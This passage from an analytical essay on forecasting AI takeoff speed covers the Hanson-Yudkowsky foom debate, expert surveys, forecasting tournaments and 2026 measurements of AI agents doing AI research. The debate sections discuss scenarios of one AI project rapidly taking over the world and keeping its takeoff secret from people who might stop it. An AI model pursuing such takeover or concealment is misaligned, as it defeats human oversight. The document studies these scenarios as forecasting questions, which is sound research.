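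The usual method of estimating r divides one long-run growth rate by another and requires steady growth, which may already have ended. Cunningham and colleagues quote a July 2026 OpenAI report that the share of its research computing power used by AI coding assistants had grown 100-fold in six months. The method does not give a reliable r when one input changes this quickly.

Cunningham and colleagues calculated how much present systems would have to raise research productivity for progress to sustain its own acceleration. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI benchmarks, and found that each additional point would have to raise productivity by about 15%. They estimated the actual gain at about 9% per point from what engineers at Anthropic said about their own productivity, though they thought the engineers had probably overstated it. They also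 believe the gain per point is rising. If it is, an average over the past two years is a poor guide to when it might pass 15%.

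## The 2008 Hanson-Yudkowsky debate over method

Applying past estimates of r to an intelligence explosion means assuming that a pattern will hold after its causes have changed. In November and December 2008, Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about when that is reasonable, in a long series of posts on Overcoming Bias, a blog they then shared. They debated again in June 2011 at Jane Street Capital, a trading firm, and Hanson restated his case in 2013. They had little more data than in 1998, but they explained much more explicitly how they reasoned without it.

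### The two positions

Hanson and Yudkowsky agreed that machine intelligence would probably appear within a century and that its impact would be almost unprecedented. Hanson said their largest disagreement was about whether a single hand-coded AI would suddenly and without warning go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. He put the chance below 1% and thought Yudkowsky put it above 10%. Yudkowsky didn't give a figure, but in 2011 he said there was very strong reason to expect an intelligence explosion inside one project.

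Yudkowsky expected programmers to push an AI along for some years, until its improvements to itself were large enough to lead to further improvements. Its capability would then rise very quickly. Hanson took this to mean that an unimportant AI could take over the world within about a week, which he thought would require its capability to double more than sixty times, or once every three hours. Yudkowsky replied that the AI would need to become only a hundred to a million times more capable (about seven to twenty doublings) before it had advanced nanotechnology, and would gain more after that.

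Yudkowsky also wrote that his argument didn't depend on foom taking only a week, and would still hold if it took two years. Hanson objected that if people could see the AI after one year, they would have another year to destroy it. Yudkowsky answered that keeping a project secret for two years was difficult but hardly unheard of. A two-year takeoff kept secret would give as little warning as a hard takeoff, even though it would last as long as a soft one.

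Hanson also expected very fast growth, but spread throughout the economy. He thought AI developers would follow common standards, trade parts of minds, and copy each other's successes, so the whole industry could grow rapidly without any project getting far ahead.

| Question | Yudkowsky | Hanson |
|---|---|---|
| How fast? | Probably within weeks once self-improvement takes hold | After a transition of several years, the economy doubles every week to month |
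| Who gains? | One project | Many firms that trade with each other |
| What makes a mind powerful? | Mostly its architecture, the basic design | Mostly its content, a vast store of knowledge and skills |
| What probably comes first? | Hand-coded AI | Whole brain emulation, a working computer copy of a particular human brain |
| What are the best precedents? | The origin of life and of human intelligence | The transitions to humans, farming and industry |

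### What keeps a lead inside one project

Hanson listed more than a dozen factors that affect how far the best competitor gets ahead of the others. A lead tends to grow if each win makes the next one easier, or if quality depends on a few crucial choices. It tends to shrink if information leaks, if competitors share standards, or if they need parts from each other. The first form of life seems to have eliminated every rival, but early farmers and industrialists gained a much smaller advantage over their neighbours. Hanson thought their advantage was smaller mainly because others could copy them.

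Yudkowsky accepted these factors and added another, how quickly a competitor can use its output to make its next improvement. At Jane Street, Hanson and Yudkowsky agreed that a faster rise is more likely to stay local if other speeds are equal. For example, if rivals take six months to copy any advance, a project that doubles its ability every two years will never be more than about 19% ahead of them, but one that doubles every month will be 64 times as capable as they are.

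Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about where such rapid doublings could come from. Hanson calculated that twenty deep insights into architecture, each making a system twice as effective, would improve it about a millionfold. He thought this was far too little for one project to overtake the world. Yudkowsky thought one or two insights might be enough, because an AI that could learn much faster than people would be able to gather knowledge for itself. Hanson compared a mind to New York, which is great because of thousands of separate things in it, while Yudkowsky compared it to a car, which has a design and a function.

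Yudkowsky also pointed out that AI programs of the time hardly ever used what another program had learned. Two programs that see the same apple form separate concepts of it, and neither can use the other's without a common language. He therefore expected most improvements to stay in the system that made them. Hanson answered that an industry with suppliers and customers can't ignore everyone else's standards the way researchers building demonstrations can.

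Even when one firm gets ahead, its rivals may survive for a long time. Yudkowsky described an analysis by Carl Shulman, who had written guest posts for the 2008 debate. It suggested that a company whose emulations ran 10% faster would soon control the whole market. But Yudkowsky also recalled a study in which some factories were five times as productive as others, and the least productive took ten years to go out of business. He conceded that a 10% lead would not be decisive in practice, but only because markets are inefficient.

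### UberTool and Engelbart

Hanson began the November exchange with an imaginary company called UberTool. It chooses tools that are useful for improving each other, improves them, and uses the better versions to improve them again. The company keeps the main results to itself until its costs are so low that it can enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked readers to imagine themselves as venture capitalists and say what would convince them that the plan had even a tiny chance. By his count, most bursts of mutual improvement had ended quickly, and no more than three had ever substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

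The next day he named Douglas Engelbart, a computer researcher, as the person he thought had come closest to trying it. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to help people solve problems, including how to design better computer tools. Communications of the ACM's *A Difficult, Unforgettable Idea* describes how his team at the Stanford Research Institute presented its work in San Francisco on 9 December 1968. The audience saw a computer mouse, hypertext, email and videoconferencing years before most people had heard of any of them.

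Engelbart had understood early what the computer, the most powerful invention of his century, could do, and a skilled team spent years carrying out his plan. Hanson thought that if any group could get far ahead of the rest of the world by improving its own tools, this one should have. Instead it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson doubted that a few more insights would have helped, even if Engelbart had been able to see modern software, because useful tools also need thousands of small improvements. He asked why a small team of AIs should succeed where UberTool would fail.

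Yudkowsky at first found the comparison between a computer mouse and a self-improving AI flabbergasting. He took it more seriously after reading part of Engelbart's 1962 paper, but replied that Engelbart's loop was "insufficiently recursive". The important factor, in his view, was how much each improvement contributed to the next. He gave the example of an optimising compiler, a program that makes other programs run faster. Suppose it optimises its own code and can then do 20% more in the same time. The extra speed lets it find another 4%, then 0.8%, and so on, but the total gain never exceeds 25%.

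Engelbart's tools may have fed back even less. Yudkowsky asked readers to suppose that Engelbart had overestimated tenfold the share of writing work spent fighting the typewriter. An expected gain of 20% would then be only 2%, because most of the hard work happens in the brain, which a mouse can't improve. A small team also gets most of its technology from other people. If it produces 1% of the progress it uses, making the team 50% more productive speeds up the total progress it uses by only 0.5%.

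Hanson questioned Yudkowsky's suggestion that a modern office worker was only 10% more productive than one with the tools of the 1950s. He also asked why only changes to the design of minds should count as recursive, since many past inventions had widened the range of things people could improve. Yudkowsky answered that most gains in office work don't help anyone build better tools, whereas an AI that could do all the work of AI research would use its improvements to do that research better.

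This is a good explanation of Engelbart's failure, but Yudkowsky reached it with hindsight, and nobody had measured how much one round of better tools helped with the next. His explanation of Eurisko has the same weakness. He considered that program more recursive than human beings because it could revise the rules it used for revising its rules, yet it stalled. Forecasting a new case requires estimating how much each improvement will help produce the next one before the outcome is known.

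Engelbart's team is also an imperfect stand-in for UberTool, because it demonstrated its inventions to about a thousand computer professionals instead of hiding them. His plan may never have had a full trial. In a speech included in *Bootstrapping Our Collective Intelligence* (Engelbart and Ruilifson, 1999), the forecaster Paul Saffo said that the industry still hadn't figured out how to use some of Engelbart's 30-year-old ideas. Karabeg (2014) writes in *Doug Engelbart’s Unfinished Revolution* that Engelbart ended his life feeling that people had understood and put into practice only 3.6% of his vision.

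If so, his failure is weaker evidence against self-improving tools, though it fits Hanson's view that good ideas need a large community before they have much effect. A single failure couldn't settle much anyway, because even someone who gave such a team a 10% chance of pulling ahead would expect it to fail.

### Test near, apply far

Hanson advised people studying subjects without data to rely on ideas that had already worked on subjects with plenty of it. He called these ideas abstractions, meaning descriptions that keep some features of a thing and ignore the rest. For example, a hammer's length and the weight of its head matter for working out how hard it hits, while its colour and texture matter more for hanging it on a wall. He thought abstractions should be judged by how useful they were for the purpose, not by how deep they seemed.

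Hanson worried that new theories are far too easy to invent. Several will fit whatever people know about a distant subject, and fitting a few known facts is a much weaker test than predicting new ones. He therefore wanted people to test theories on subjects where they can make many forecasts and soon see the results. Companies often asked him whether prediction markets, in which people bet on future events, could forecast the distant future. He said they could, but that anyone who doubted the method should first try it on questions that would be settled soon.

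Hanson thought the best available abstractions for forecasting takeoff speed came from research on economic growth, where hundreds of people had spent decades checking theories against data and each other. In 2013 he argued that many dozens of factors affecting growth had come and gone over the last few million years, but only three events had produced a large and lasting increase in the growth rate. On this view, an AI's ability to redesign itself would be one more factor. If there had been sixty such factors, and each of the three events had a single cause, a new factor would have a one in twenty chance of causing another such increase.

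Hanson called this kind of evidence useful but weak. In 2008 he estimated a 25–50% chance that the series of growth modes would not continue roughly as before, so he was less confident in the pattern than Yudkowsky sometimes implied.

Hanson's rule is sensible, but it leaves open how similar a nearby case has to be. Growth theories have a track record on economies in which people do the work, and an economy run by AIs could be very different. Yudkowsky asked how Hanson would have forecast human intelligence using only abstractions that could have been tested before humans existed. Hanson replied that observers at the time might not have had enough evidence to make a decent forecast. This concession was important because Yudkowsky thought AI would be a change of the same kind.

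### The weak inside view

Forecasters often contrast the outside view, which starts from the record of similar past cases, with the inside view, which works out what will cause what in the case at hand. Yudkowsky thought the right choice depended on the problem:

- Where people can predict each part precisely, they can use a strong inside view even for something new. Engineers could calculate the path of the first Moon rocket before its launch.
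- Where there are many similar cases and people tend to be too optimistic, as with estimates of how long a project will take, the outside view does better.
- Where the underlying causes have changed, both methods fail. Forecasters can still use a "weak inside view", a causal account that supports loose conclusions about direction, but only when the evidence is lopsided.

He applied the last of these to Moore's law. Human thought was one of the main causes of the trend, and all the data came from engineers whose brains ran at the same speed. If better-designed minds running a million times faster took over the work, progress ought to speed up. He would not say by how much, or whether growth would still be exponential.

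Hanson could accept this much, since he also expected machine intelligence to speed up growth. But foom requires a rise so fast that a single project can overtake the world, and showing that growth would speed up doesn't show that it would speed up that much. Yudkowsky had two further arguments for a large and sudden rise.

Yudkowsky argued that natural selection, working at a roughly constant rate, had improved brains at a steady or slightly accelerating pace. Human brains had then produced exponential progress in technology while staying about the same themselves. Once that progress also improved the minds behind it, he expected it either to stall or to explode. Only an exact balance of diminishing returns would keep it at a pace people could follow, and he called this narrow target a keyhole.

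The equations for AI research support part of this, but they allow growth that speeds up and still takes years. Yudkowsky's conclusion holds only if the first doublings are also short.

Yudkowsky based his forecast of a fast takeoff partly on what he called an antiprediction, a forecast that sounds bold but only rules out a narrow possibility, such as telling someone they won't win the lottery. A processor running at two billion steps a second performs about 10^15 steps in a week and nearly 10^19 in a century. He argued that the range between those figures was narrow, so an AI that took off at all would probably do so in less than a week or more than a century.

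The target's apparent size depends on the scale. Yudkowsky used a logarithmic scale from the Planck time, an extremely short interval in physics, to the age of the universe, and the range from a week to a century covers about 6% of it. He admitted that this version of the argument was naive. Hanson said he felt like the woman in a Monty Python sketch who agrees to give up her liver after hearing how vast the universe is. More than half of Yudkowsky's scale is shorter than a single processor step, and leaving that part out raises the share to 14%. Accounting for the time that experiments and chip factories take would probably raise it further.

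### One record, several explanations

Yudkowsky's main objection to Hanson's rule was that past data usually fit more than one abstraction. Moore's law could relate computing power to time, to investment, or to the amount of thinking that researchers do. Investment and thinking both grew over time, so the past data fit all three relations. But the relations give very different forecasts once researchers run on the chips they design. If computing power has been doubling every two years and researchers begin to think a hundred times faster, the relation with time still predicts a doubling in two years, while the relation with thinking predicts one in about a week.

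Yudkowsky built a simple model on the relation with thinking. In effect, if y is the amount of time that the researchers have experienced, their computers run at speed e^y. When the researchers run on those computers, their experienced time passes at the same speed, so

dy/dt = e^y

y = −ln(C − t)

The speed of the computers is then 1/(C − t), where the constant C depends on the starting speed. This is a hyperbola that becomes infinite when t reaches C. Yudkowsky expected the model to hold only as long as Moore's law would otherwise have stayed exponential.

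Hanson found this unpersuasive. He said that anyone can make growth go to infinity by choosing two things that speed each other up and ignoring diminishing returns and everything else. He argued that dozens of factors usually develop together, with several such loops among them, and that growth is still exponential, with rare jumps to a faster rate. He preferred his own 1998 model of an economy with machine workers, in which productivity rises with practice.

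Yudkowsky replied that Hanson's model had cheaper workers but none who thought faster than people. He argued that a hundred times as many researchers can't do in one year what the original number could do in a hundred years, because each discovery builds on earlier ones. Hanson answered that economists usually begin with a single measure of labour, which combines the number of workers with their hours, training and speed.

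Hanson and Yudkowsky could not agree on which model counted as tested. Yudkowsky wanted to know how many new assumptions someone could add to a standard model before it became a new one. Hanson thought specialists in economic growth could best judge this, and suggested his colleague Garrett Jones. Yudkowsky was interested, but doubted that a specialist would know from experience with human economies which assumptions would fail for AIs.

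Yudkowsky had a point, because nobody had observed an economy of machine researchers and so neither model had been tested on one. Hanson's model used components with a longer track record, which is some reason to prefer it, but that record could not show whether faster thinking has the same effect as more workers.

### Three cases with known outcomes

Yudkowsky found it hard to think of a historical case in which a trend and a causal account had clearly conflicted. The fall in American house prices, then under way, comes fairly close. Yudkowsky used it as a warning against extrapolation and asked Hanson how anyone following his rule could have profited from the financial crisis. Hanson's published reply addressed only the question about human intelligence.

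Average American house prices had rarely fallen since the 1930s, but they dropped by about a quarter between 2006 and 2012. A forecaster who extended the national trend would have been badly wrong, while one who looked at housing booms in other rich countries would have done better, because prices in Japan, Britain and Finland had fallen after the booms of the late 1980s. Both could have said they relied on nearby cases, so Hanson's rule would not have been enough to choose between them.

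The weak inside view would have done about as well as Yudkowsky claimed it could. Lenders were giving mortgages to people who could repay them only if house prices kept rising, and prices could not rise faster than incomes forever. This was a good reason to expect prices to fall, but not to expect it in any particular year, and anyone who bet on a fall in 2004 was two years early.

Eurisko is closer to the subject of takeoff, and Hanson's approach does better there. A causal account could easily have suggested acceleration, because each improved rule could help the program find others. The history of tools that improve each other suggested that the gains would soon run out, and they did. Yudkowsky's approach allowed for either a stall or an explosion, but it would not have predicted which would happen without an estimate of the feedback loop's strength.

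Moravec's 1988 forecast was a problem for both rules. According to Yudkowsky, Moravec's calculations implied that AI should have arrived by 2008, even though Moravec had underestimated how powerful that year's supercomputers would be. The price of computing followed a well-tested trend, and "more computing makes machines more intelligent" was a plausible causal account. The forecast's weak step was assuming that AI would arrive once a computer matched the brain's hardware, which nobody had been able to test.

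### Why neither persuaded the other

Hanson and Yudkowsky both knew of a theorem by the game theorist Robert Aumann that implied they should not be able to keep disagreeing. It applies to ideal reasoners who start with the same assumptions, know each other's opinions, and know that they know them. At Jane Street, Yudkowsky called their failure to agree "really quite embarrassing".

He had illustrated the problem in 2008 with a coin toss. Suppose Alice has evidence that favours heads by four to one, so she reports an 80% chance of heads. Bob hears this and says he now puts the chance at 25%. If Bob has taken Alice's evidence fully into account, he must have separate evidence that favours tails by twelve to one, and she should move to 25% as well. But if he trusted her only enough to count her evidence as two to one, his own evidence favours tails by just six to one. Alice, who still trusts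 her evidence in full, will then move only to 40%. Although they agree about the arithmetic, their estimates differ because Bob considers Alice less reliable than she considers herself.

Each man had theories about why the other was less reliable. Hanson thought Yudkowsky relied too much on abstractions of his own that few others had adopted. He also thought the foom scenario flattered would-be Einsteins, because in it a few brilliant people would determine the fate of the universe. During the debate he described psychological research on how people think about distant events. In one experiment, students were more confident that a study would confirm a theory when they expected the study to take place further in the future.

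Yudkowsky thought Hanson treated minds as black boxes that became cheaper and more numerous but never much smarter. He suspected that Hanson's demand for tested abstractions was not his real objection, since Hanson had accepted untested steps in his own model. Hanson replied that he had explicitly discussed faster emulations and that every usable model leaves out detail. He added that people usually fault economists' models for having too little human detail, not too much.

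Hanson and Yudkowsky also had trouble describing each other's views. Yudkowsky warned that his summary of Hanson's scenario might be a straw man, and said that one of Hanson's summaries did not represent his own views "even poorly". When readers asked for the core of the argument, Hanson wrote that there was "just not much there". Yudkowsky answered by listing his positions without defending them.

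The Jane Street audience voted on whether the first to achieve an intelligence explosion would quickly control a much larger share of their new world than the pioneers of farming and industry had of theirs. Before the debate, 45 people agreed and 40 disagreed. Afterwards, 32 agreed and 33 disagreed, so the number taking a side had fallen from 85 to 65. Hanson had gained ground, but he thought this probably reflected little on him because contrarians usually win such debates.

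Hanson and Yudkowsky each sometimes used the other's method. Yudkowsky cited the origins of life and human intelligence as precedents, and Hanson gave a causal account of how an emulation project might get far ahead. He said in 2011 that a nearly finished emulation is useless, but a finished one works as well as a person. If computers are already cheap when a team completes the last step, that team can suddenly run a great many emulations at high speed. He thought this relatively unlikely because he expected computing to be the last piece to become affordable.

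Hanson accepted that sudden local gains were possible. For emulations, he could identify the step that would produce one, and he wanted an equally specific reason to expect a threshold in hand-coded AI. Yudkowsky thought the difference between chimpanzees and humans was such a reason, but Hanson attributed most of that difference to culture.

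## Surveys and forecasting tournaments

Researchers can survey a few thousand people on the question Hanson and Yudkowsky debated. Averaging many opinions removes some error. If each expert's estimate of a probability is typically off by 30 percentage points in a random direction, the average of 300 estimates will typically be off by less than two. But averaging doesn't remove errors that everyone shares. If all 300 experts have read the same arguments and their estimates lean 20 points too high, the average will too. AI experts haven't seen a takeoff, and they work from the same growth records, precedents and models as everyone else. A survey adds their judgement of that evidence, so its value depends on how good expert judgement is on questions of this kind.

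### When expert judgement is reliable

Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, drew on psychological research showing that expert performance depends heavily on the task. Experts tend to do well if they face similar cases repeatedly, soon learn whether they were right, and can divide the problem into parts. Forecasting takeoff speed meets hardly any of these conditions, unlike forecasting the weather.

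| Condition | Tomorrow's weather | Takeoff speed |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated cases | One every day | None so far |
| Quick feedback | The next day | Only during or after the event |
| Can be divided into parts | Yes | Partly, as in models of AI research |
| Agreement on what counts as the outcome | A rain gauge settles it | Definitions differ |

Knowing the technology well doesn't make up for this. One of the five cases that Armstrong and his co-authors examined was the 1956 Dartmouth conference, which gave AI its name. Its organisers were among the best-qualified people in the world, and they had divided the subject into topics such as language and neural networks. They thought ten people could make a significant advance on one or more of these in a summer, which was far too optimistic. The paper concludes that experts are generally overconfident and that their forecasts of when AI will arrive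 have been poor. *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, which reports a poll that the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom ran in 2012 and 2013, notes that such forecasts cluster around 25 years ahead, regardless of when they are made. If the expected date moves a year later every year, forecasters are learning little from earlier dates that passed without AI arriving.

Armstrong and colleagues also found that explicit models do better than unaided judgement. This favours the equations for AI research over a survey, but only modestly, because several of the equations' most important inputs are experts' guesses.

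### What AI researchers expect after human-level AI

AI Impacts has conducted the longest-running series of large surveys. Since 2016, it has questioned researchers who publish at leading AI conferences and journals. For the 2023 edition, it wrote to everyone whose address it could find and paid participants $50 each. Of the 18,459 people with working addresses, 2,778 (15%) responded. The 2022 edition had 738 respondents, a 17% response rate. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* reports on a further edition from 2024.

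The takeoff questions start from "high-level machine intelligence", the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Each respondent answered only one of three questions, so each question had about 300 responses in 2023. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that the medians had hardly changed since 2016.

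| Question | Answers in 2023 | Median in 2016 | Median in 2022 and 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will technology improve dramatically faster (for example, tenfold) within 2 years of that point? | 298 | 20% | 20% |
| Within 30 years? | 298 | 80% | 80% |
| Will there be AI vastly better than humans at all professions within 2 years of that point? | 282 | 10% | 10% |
| Within 30 years? | 282 | 50% | 60% |
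| Is the argument for an intelligence explosion broadly correct? | 299 | 41–60% | 41–60% |

The last question described a feedback loop in which AI does nearly all research and makes technological progress more than ten times faster in under five years.

A takeoff lasting weeks would make AI vastly better than humans within two years, so nobody can consistently consider such a takeoff more likely than the two-year outcome. The median probability of a hard takeoff should therefore be at most 10%. The median respondent also gave a 40% chance that the change would take more than thirty years or never happen. Müller and Bostrom had asked 170 people a similar question, and the median probabilities were 10% within two years and 75% within thirty.

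These medians hide a lot of disagreement. In AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), 9% of respondents thought the argument for an intelligence explosion was "quite likely" to be correct, 20% "likely", 24% "about even", 24% "unlikely" and 23% "quite unlikely". The median answer was "about even", but it would have been "unlikely" if about ten of the 299 respondents had moved from the first of those answers to the second.

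The stability of the answers is harder to interpret. Between 2022 and 2023, as ChatGPT became famous, the date by which researchers gave high-level machine intelligence a 50% chance of arriving moved from 2060 to 2047, but the takeoff medians did not change. Researchers may have had a settled view that new language models gave them no reason to revise, but it is at least as likely that many were choosing a round number for something they had rarely considered. Only 7.6% said they had thought a great deal about when such AI would arrive, and presumably even fewer had thought as much about the years after it.

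A response rate of 15% could also bias the results. AI Impacts compared samples of respondents and non-respondents, and found that industry researchers were only 61% as common among the respondents. This might matter for takeoff, because Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* and found academics more sceptical of explosive growth than those at the leading AI companies. If the same is true of the whole field, the survey medians are a little too low as a measure of what researchers believe. They could still be too high as forecasts, since people who work at AI companies may have more reason to expect great things from AI.

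### How wording changes the answers

AI Impacts tests the effect of wording by putting different versions of a question to randomly chosen groups. In 2023, one group forecast when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people (high-level machine intelligence), and another forecast when they would be able to do every occupation. Machines that can do every task can presumably do every occupation, yet the first group's forecast reached 50% in 2047 and the second group's in 2116. Respondents also expected automating the job of AI researcher to take longer than reaching high-level machine intelligence, which is inconsistent if AI research consists of tasks. This inconsistency makes the answers about takeoff hard to interpret, because the feedback loop depends on AI that can do AI research.

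A smaller change, to the format of the answer, also had a large effect. Some respondents named the year by which they would give high-level machine intelligence a 50% chance, and their combined answer was 17 years away. Others gave probabilities for fixed years, and their answers implied 34 years. The takeoff questions use only the second format, with fixed periods of two and thirty years. If the format has the same effect there, people asked to name a number of years would have predicted a shorter takeoff.

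The question about superintelligence has another ambiguity, because AI can count as "vastly better" by being either vastly more capable or vastly cheaper. An AI no more capable than a good lawyer would qualify in law if it cost a thousandth as much, though few people would call it superintelligent. Some respondents may have been thinking of falling prices and others of a machine far beyond human understanding.

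AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods argues that the surveys are better than the unstated guesses policymakers would otherwise rely on, but recommends treating the forecasts as rough estimates. That seems right. The surveys are good evidence that a fast takeoff is not a fringe idea among AI researchers, but they give little support to any particular probability.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

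Asking about milestones with fixed dates lets researchers check forecasters' accuracy in a way that surveys about the distant future don't. Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on threats to humanity. *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* reports that 89 experts and 80 superforecasters (generalists who were unusually accurate in earlier contests) took part. They forecast alone and in teams, and could win money for accuracy and for reasoning that improved others' forecasts.

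The organisers hoped that discussion would bring the AI experts and superforecasters closer to agreement, but Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* reports that it didn't. The AI experts' median estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100 was 3%, about eight times the superforecasters' 0.38%.

Several questions asked how well AI would score on standard tests by mid-2025. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, both groups expected too little. The institute calculated how likely each group had thought the scores that AI actually reached:

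| Test | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |

AI's gold-medal performance at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad surprised both groups even more.

The experts clearly did better here. If the three results were independent, they would favour the experts' view of AI progress over the superforecasters' by about 17 to one. But all three had much the same cause, the rapid improvement of language models after 2022, so someone who underestimated that improvement would have been wrong all three times. If they are counted as one result, the odds in favour of the experts' view fall to two or three to one.

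The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found experts and superforecasters about equally accurate across all 38 questions that had been settled by mid-2025, which covered climate change, nuclear war and pandemics as well as AI. But the superforecasters' skill had not carried over to AI, which was changing unusually fast. Forecasters who rely on past rates of change will usually do well, but they will predict developments too late whenever the rate rises.

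### A panel that answers every month

The institute has since set up the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which surveys AI scientists, economists, policy researchers, people in industry and superforecasters every month. Its members get more feedback than the tournament's participants did, but they have made the same kind of mistake about AI progress.

In one survey, the median expert predicted that the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of hard programming problems, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* notes that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on one quarter's problems soon after the survey closed. The forecast looks about four years too slow, although the problems change over time, so later scores could be lower.

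In April and May 2026 the panel forecast METR's time horizon, which is the length of software task, measured by how long a human expert takes, that AI can complete at a given success rate. At an 80% success rate, the horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. Before the survey closed, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos model. Experts expected the horizon to reach eight hours in 2030, and superforecasters expected this in 2028. By late 2026 the best models often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, so the experts' date is probably too late.

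The same survey asked about artificial general intelligence, defined as AI that outperforms 90% of professionals on nearly all the non-physical work in every such occupation, at no more than five times the cost. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree it existed before 2100. Assuming this happens, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. Allowing for the 20% chance that it doesn't, an expert with these views would give it an even chance by around 2057.

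The panel's question closest to takeoff shows how easily such results can be misread. It asked what share of panelists would choose each scenario as the best description of 2030. The average expert answered 23% for "rapid" progress, in which AI collapses years of research into days or weeks. *Introducing LEAP* reported this as the probability that the average expert gave to rapid progress by 2030. titotal's *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* pointed out the mistake. An expert who was sure that progress would be moderate, but expected 23% of colleagues to call it rapid, would answer 23%. So would one who saw a 23% chance that everyone would call it rapid. The institute later corrected its summary.

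### From milestones to takeoff

If forecasters keep underestimating AI progress, they may be underestimating takeoff speed too, but this is limited evidence for a very fast takeoff. Suppose that in 2026 someone expects AI to be able to automate 20% of cognitive work in 2040 and all of it in 2050, a takeoff of ten years on Davidson's measure. If all progress then happens twice as fast as expected, the dates become 2033 and 2038, so takeoff starts seven years earlier but still lasts five years. For takeoff to last ten weeks, progress between the two points would have to be about fifty times as fast as expected, and forecasters can't tell from test scores before the first point whether it will be.

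High scores don't much favour either side of the old debate over takeoff speed. In 2021 Yudkowsky thought AI was at least twice as likely to win olympiad gold by 2025 as Christiano did, so AI's success counts modestly in Yudkowsky's favour. But Christiano also expected steep progress, and high scores before AI reaches human level are compatible with both a continuous takeoff and a sudden one. They count mainly against people who expected AI to improve slowly, many of whom had no view on what would happen after it reached human level.

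A good record is also weak evidence that a forecaster can predict takeoff. Forecasters who predicted a single year of progress did much better than those in the tournament. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that in a survey about 2025, the combined forecast was about right on benchmarks but too low on AI companies' revenue. But extending the recent trend is usually enough to forecast one year well. Someone who did this every year would build an excellent record but fail to predict a change in the trend, which is what matters for takeoff.

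Forecasters could get more relevant feedback from questions that link an early observation to a later effect. METR's *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025) describes a pilot survey that asked eight experts and ten superforecasters how much AI progress would accelerate if AI systems achieved certain results on tests of their ability to do AI research. Eighteen people are too few for the averages to mean much. But if AI systems achieve one of those results and progress doesn't accelerate as predicted, the forecasters will learn something about the feedback loop, possibly years before a takeoff is complete.

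## Measurements of AI doing AI research

By 2026, AI systems were doing enough AI research for companies and outside evaluators to measure how well they did it and whether it sped up progress. These measurements are the first direct data on the feedback that Good described in 1965. The data are partial because people still choose the research questions, judge the results and step in when a system gets stuck, and takeoff speed depends on what happens once nobody has to do those things.

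### Tasks that agents finish alone

In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a report from November, the company estimated how often its agents complete the tasks its researchers give them. An agent is an AI model that uses a computer to work through a task in many steps. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives these success rates for agents working without human help:

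| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success rates also differed by type of work. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved watching training runs for problems, but only 25% of tasks that involved writing the code that runs finished models.

OpenAI cautioned that its researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate. Suppose agents succeed at 70% of easy tasks and 10% of hard ones. If easy tasks go from 22% of the total to 60%, overall success doubles from 23% to 46%, even though the agents are no better. The mix could also have shifted toward harder tasks. In an earlier report from September, also called *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI noted that researchers were delegating longer and more high-level tasks. If that continued, the agents improved by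 more than the table suggests.

The September report also shows that the agents still relied on people. Very little of the agents' output was high-level planning, and more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention.

The 46% and 35% figures cover only the tasks that researchers chose to delegate, not all AI research. Anthropic's index comes closer to measuring a share of the whole. Anthropic estimated that its Claude models led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). "Led" means that Claude did most of a task from a broad instruction while a person supervised. The index weights tasks by how much working time they would take a person, but it relies partly on Claude's own ratings.

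### Whether people work faster

An agent that finishes a task may save little time if someone has to explain the task first and check the result afterwards. METR's controlled trials directly measured how long tasks took with and without AI. Experienced open-source developers listed the tasks they planned to do, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. In the first trial, in early 2025, tasks took 19% longer with AI.

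A second trial began in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. In a February update, METR (2026) reported that the ten developers from the first trial took 18% less time with AI and the 47 new ones took 4% less, but both results were compatible with no effect.

METR thinks these figures are probably too low, because some developers refused to work without AI and others held back the tasks on which it helped most. One developer avoided submitting tasks that would take 20 hours without AI and two hours with it. If a developer has one such task and nine ten-hour tasks that AI doesn't speed up, AI saves about 16% of the total time, but a trial that leaves out that task would show no saving. This trial design works less well as AI becomes more useful, so it would be a poor way to detect a takeoff.

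Surveys avoid this problem but depend on people's impressions. In the first trial, developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had actually slowed them down. In a later survey by METR (2026), participants said AI had made them three times as fast at the median, but had raised the value of their work by a factor of only 1.4 to 2. METR's staff, who knew about the earlier mistake, gave the lowest estimates of any group.

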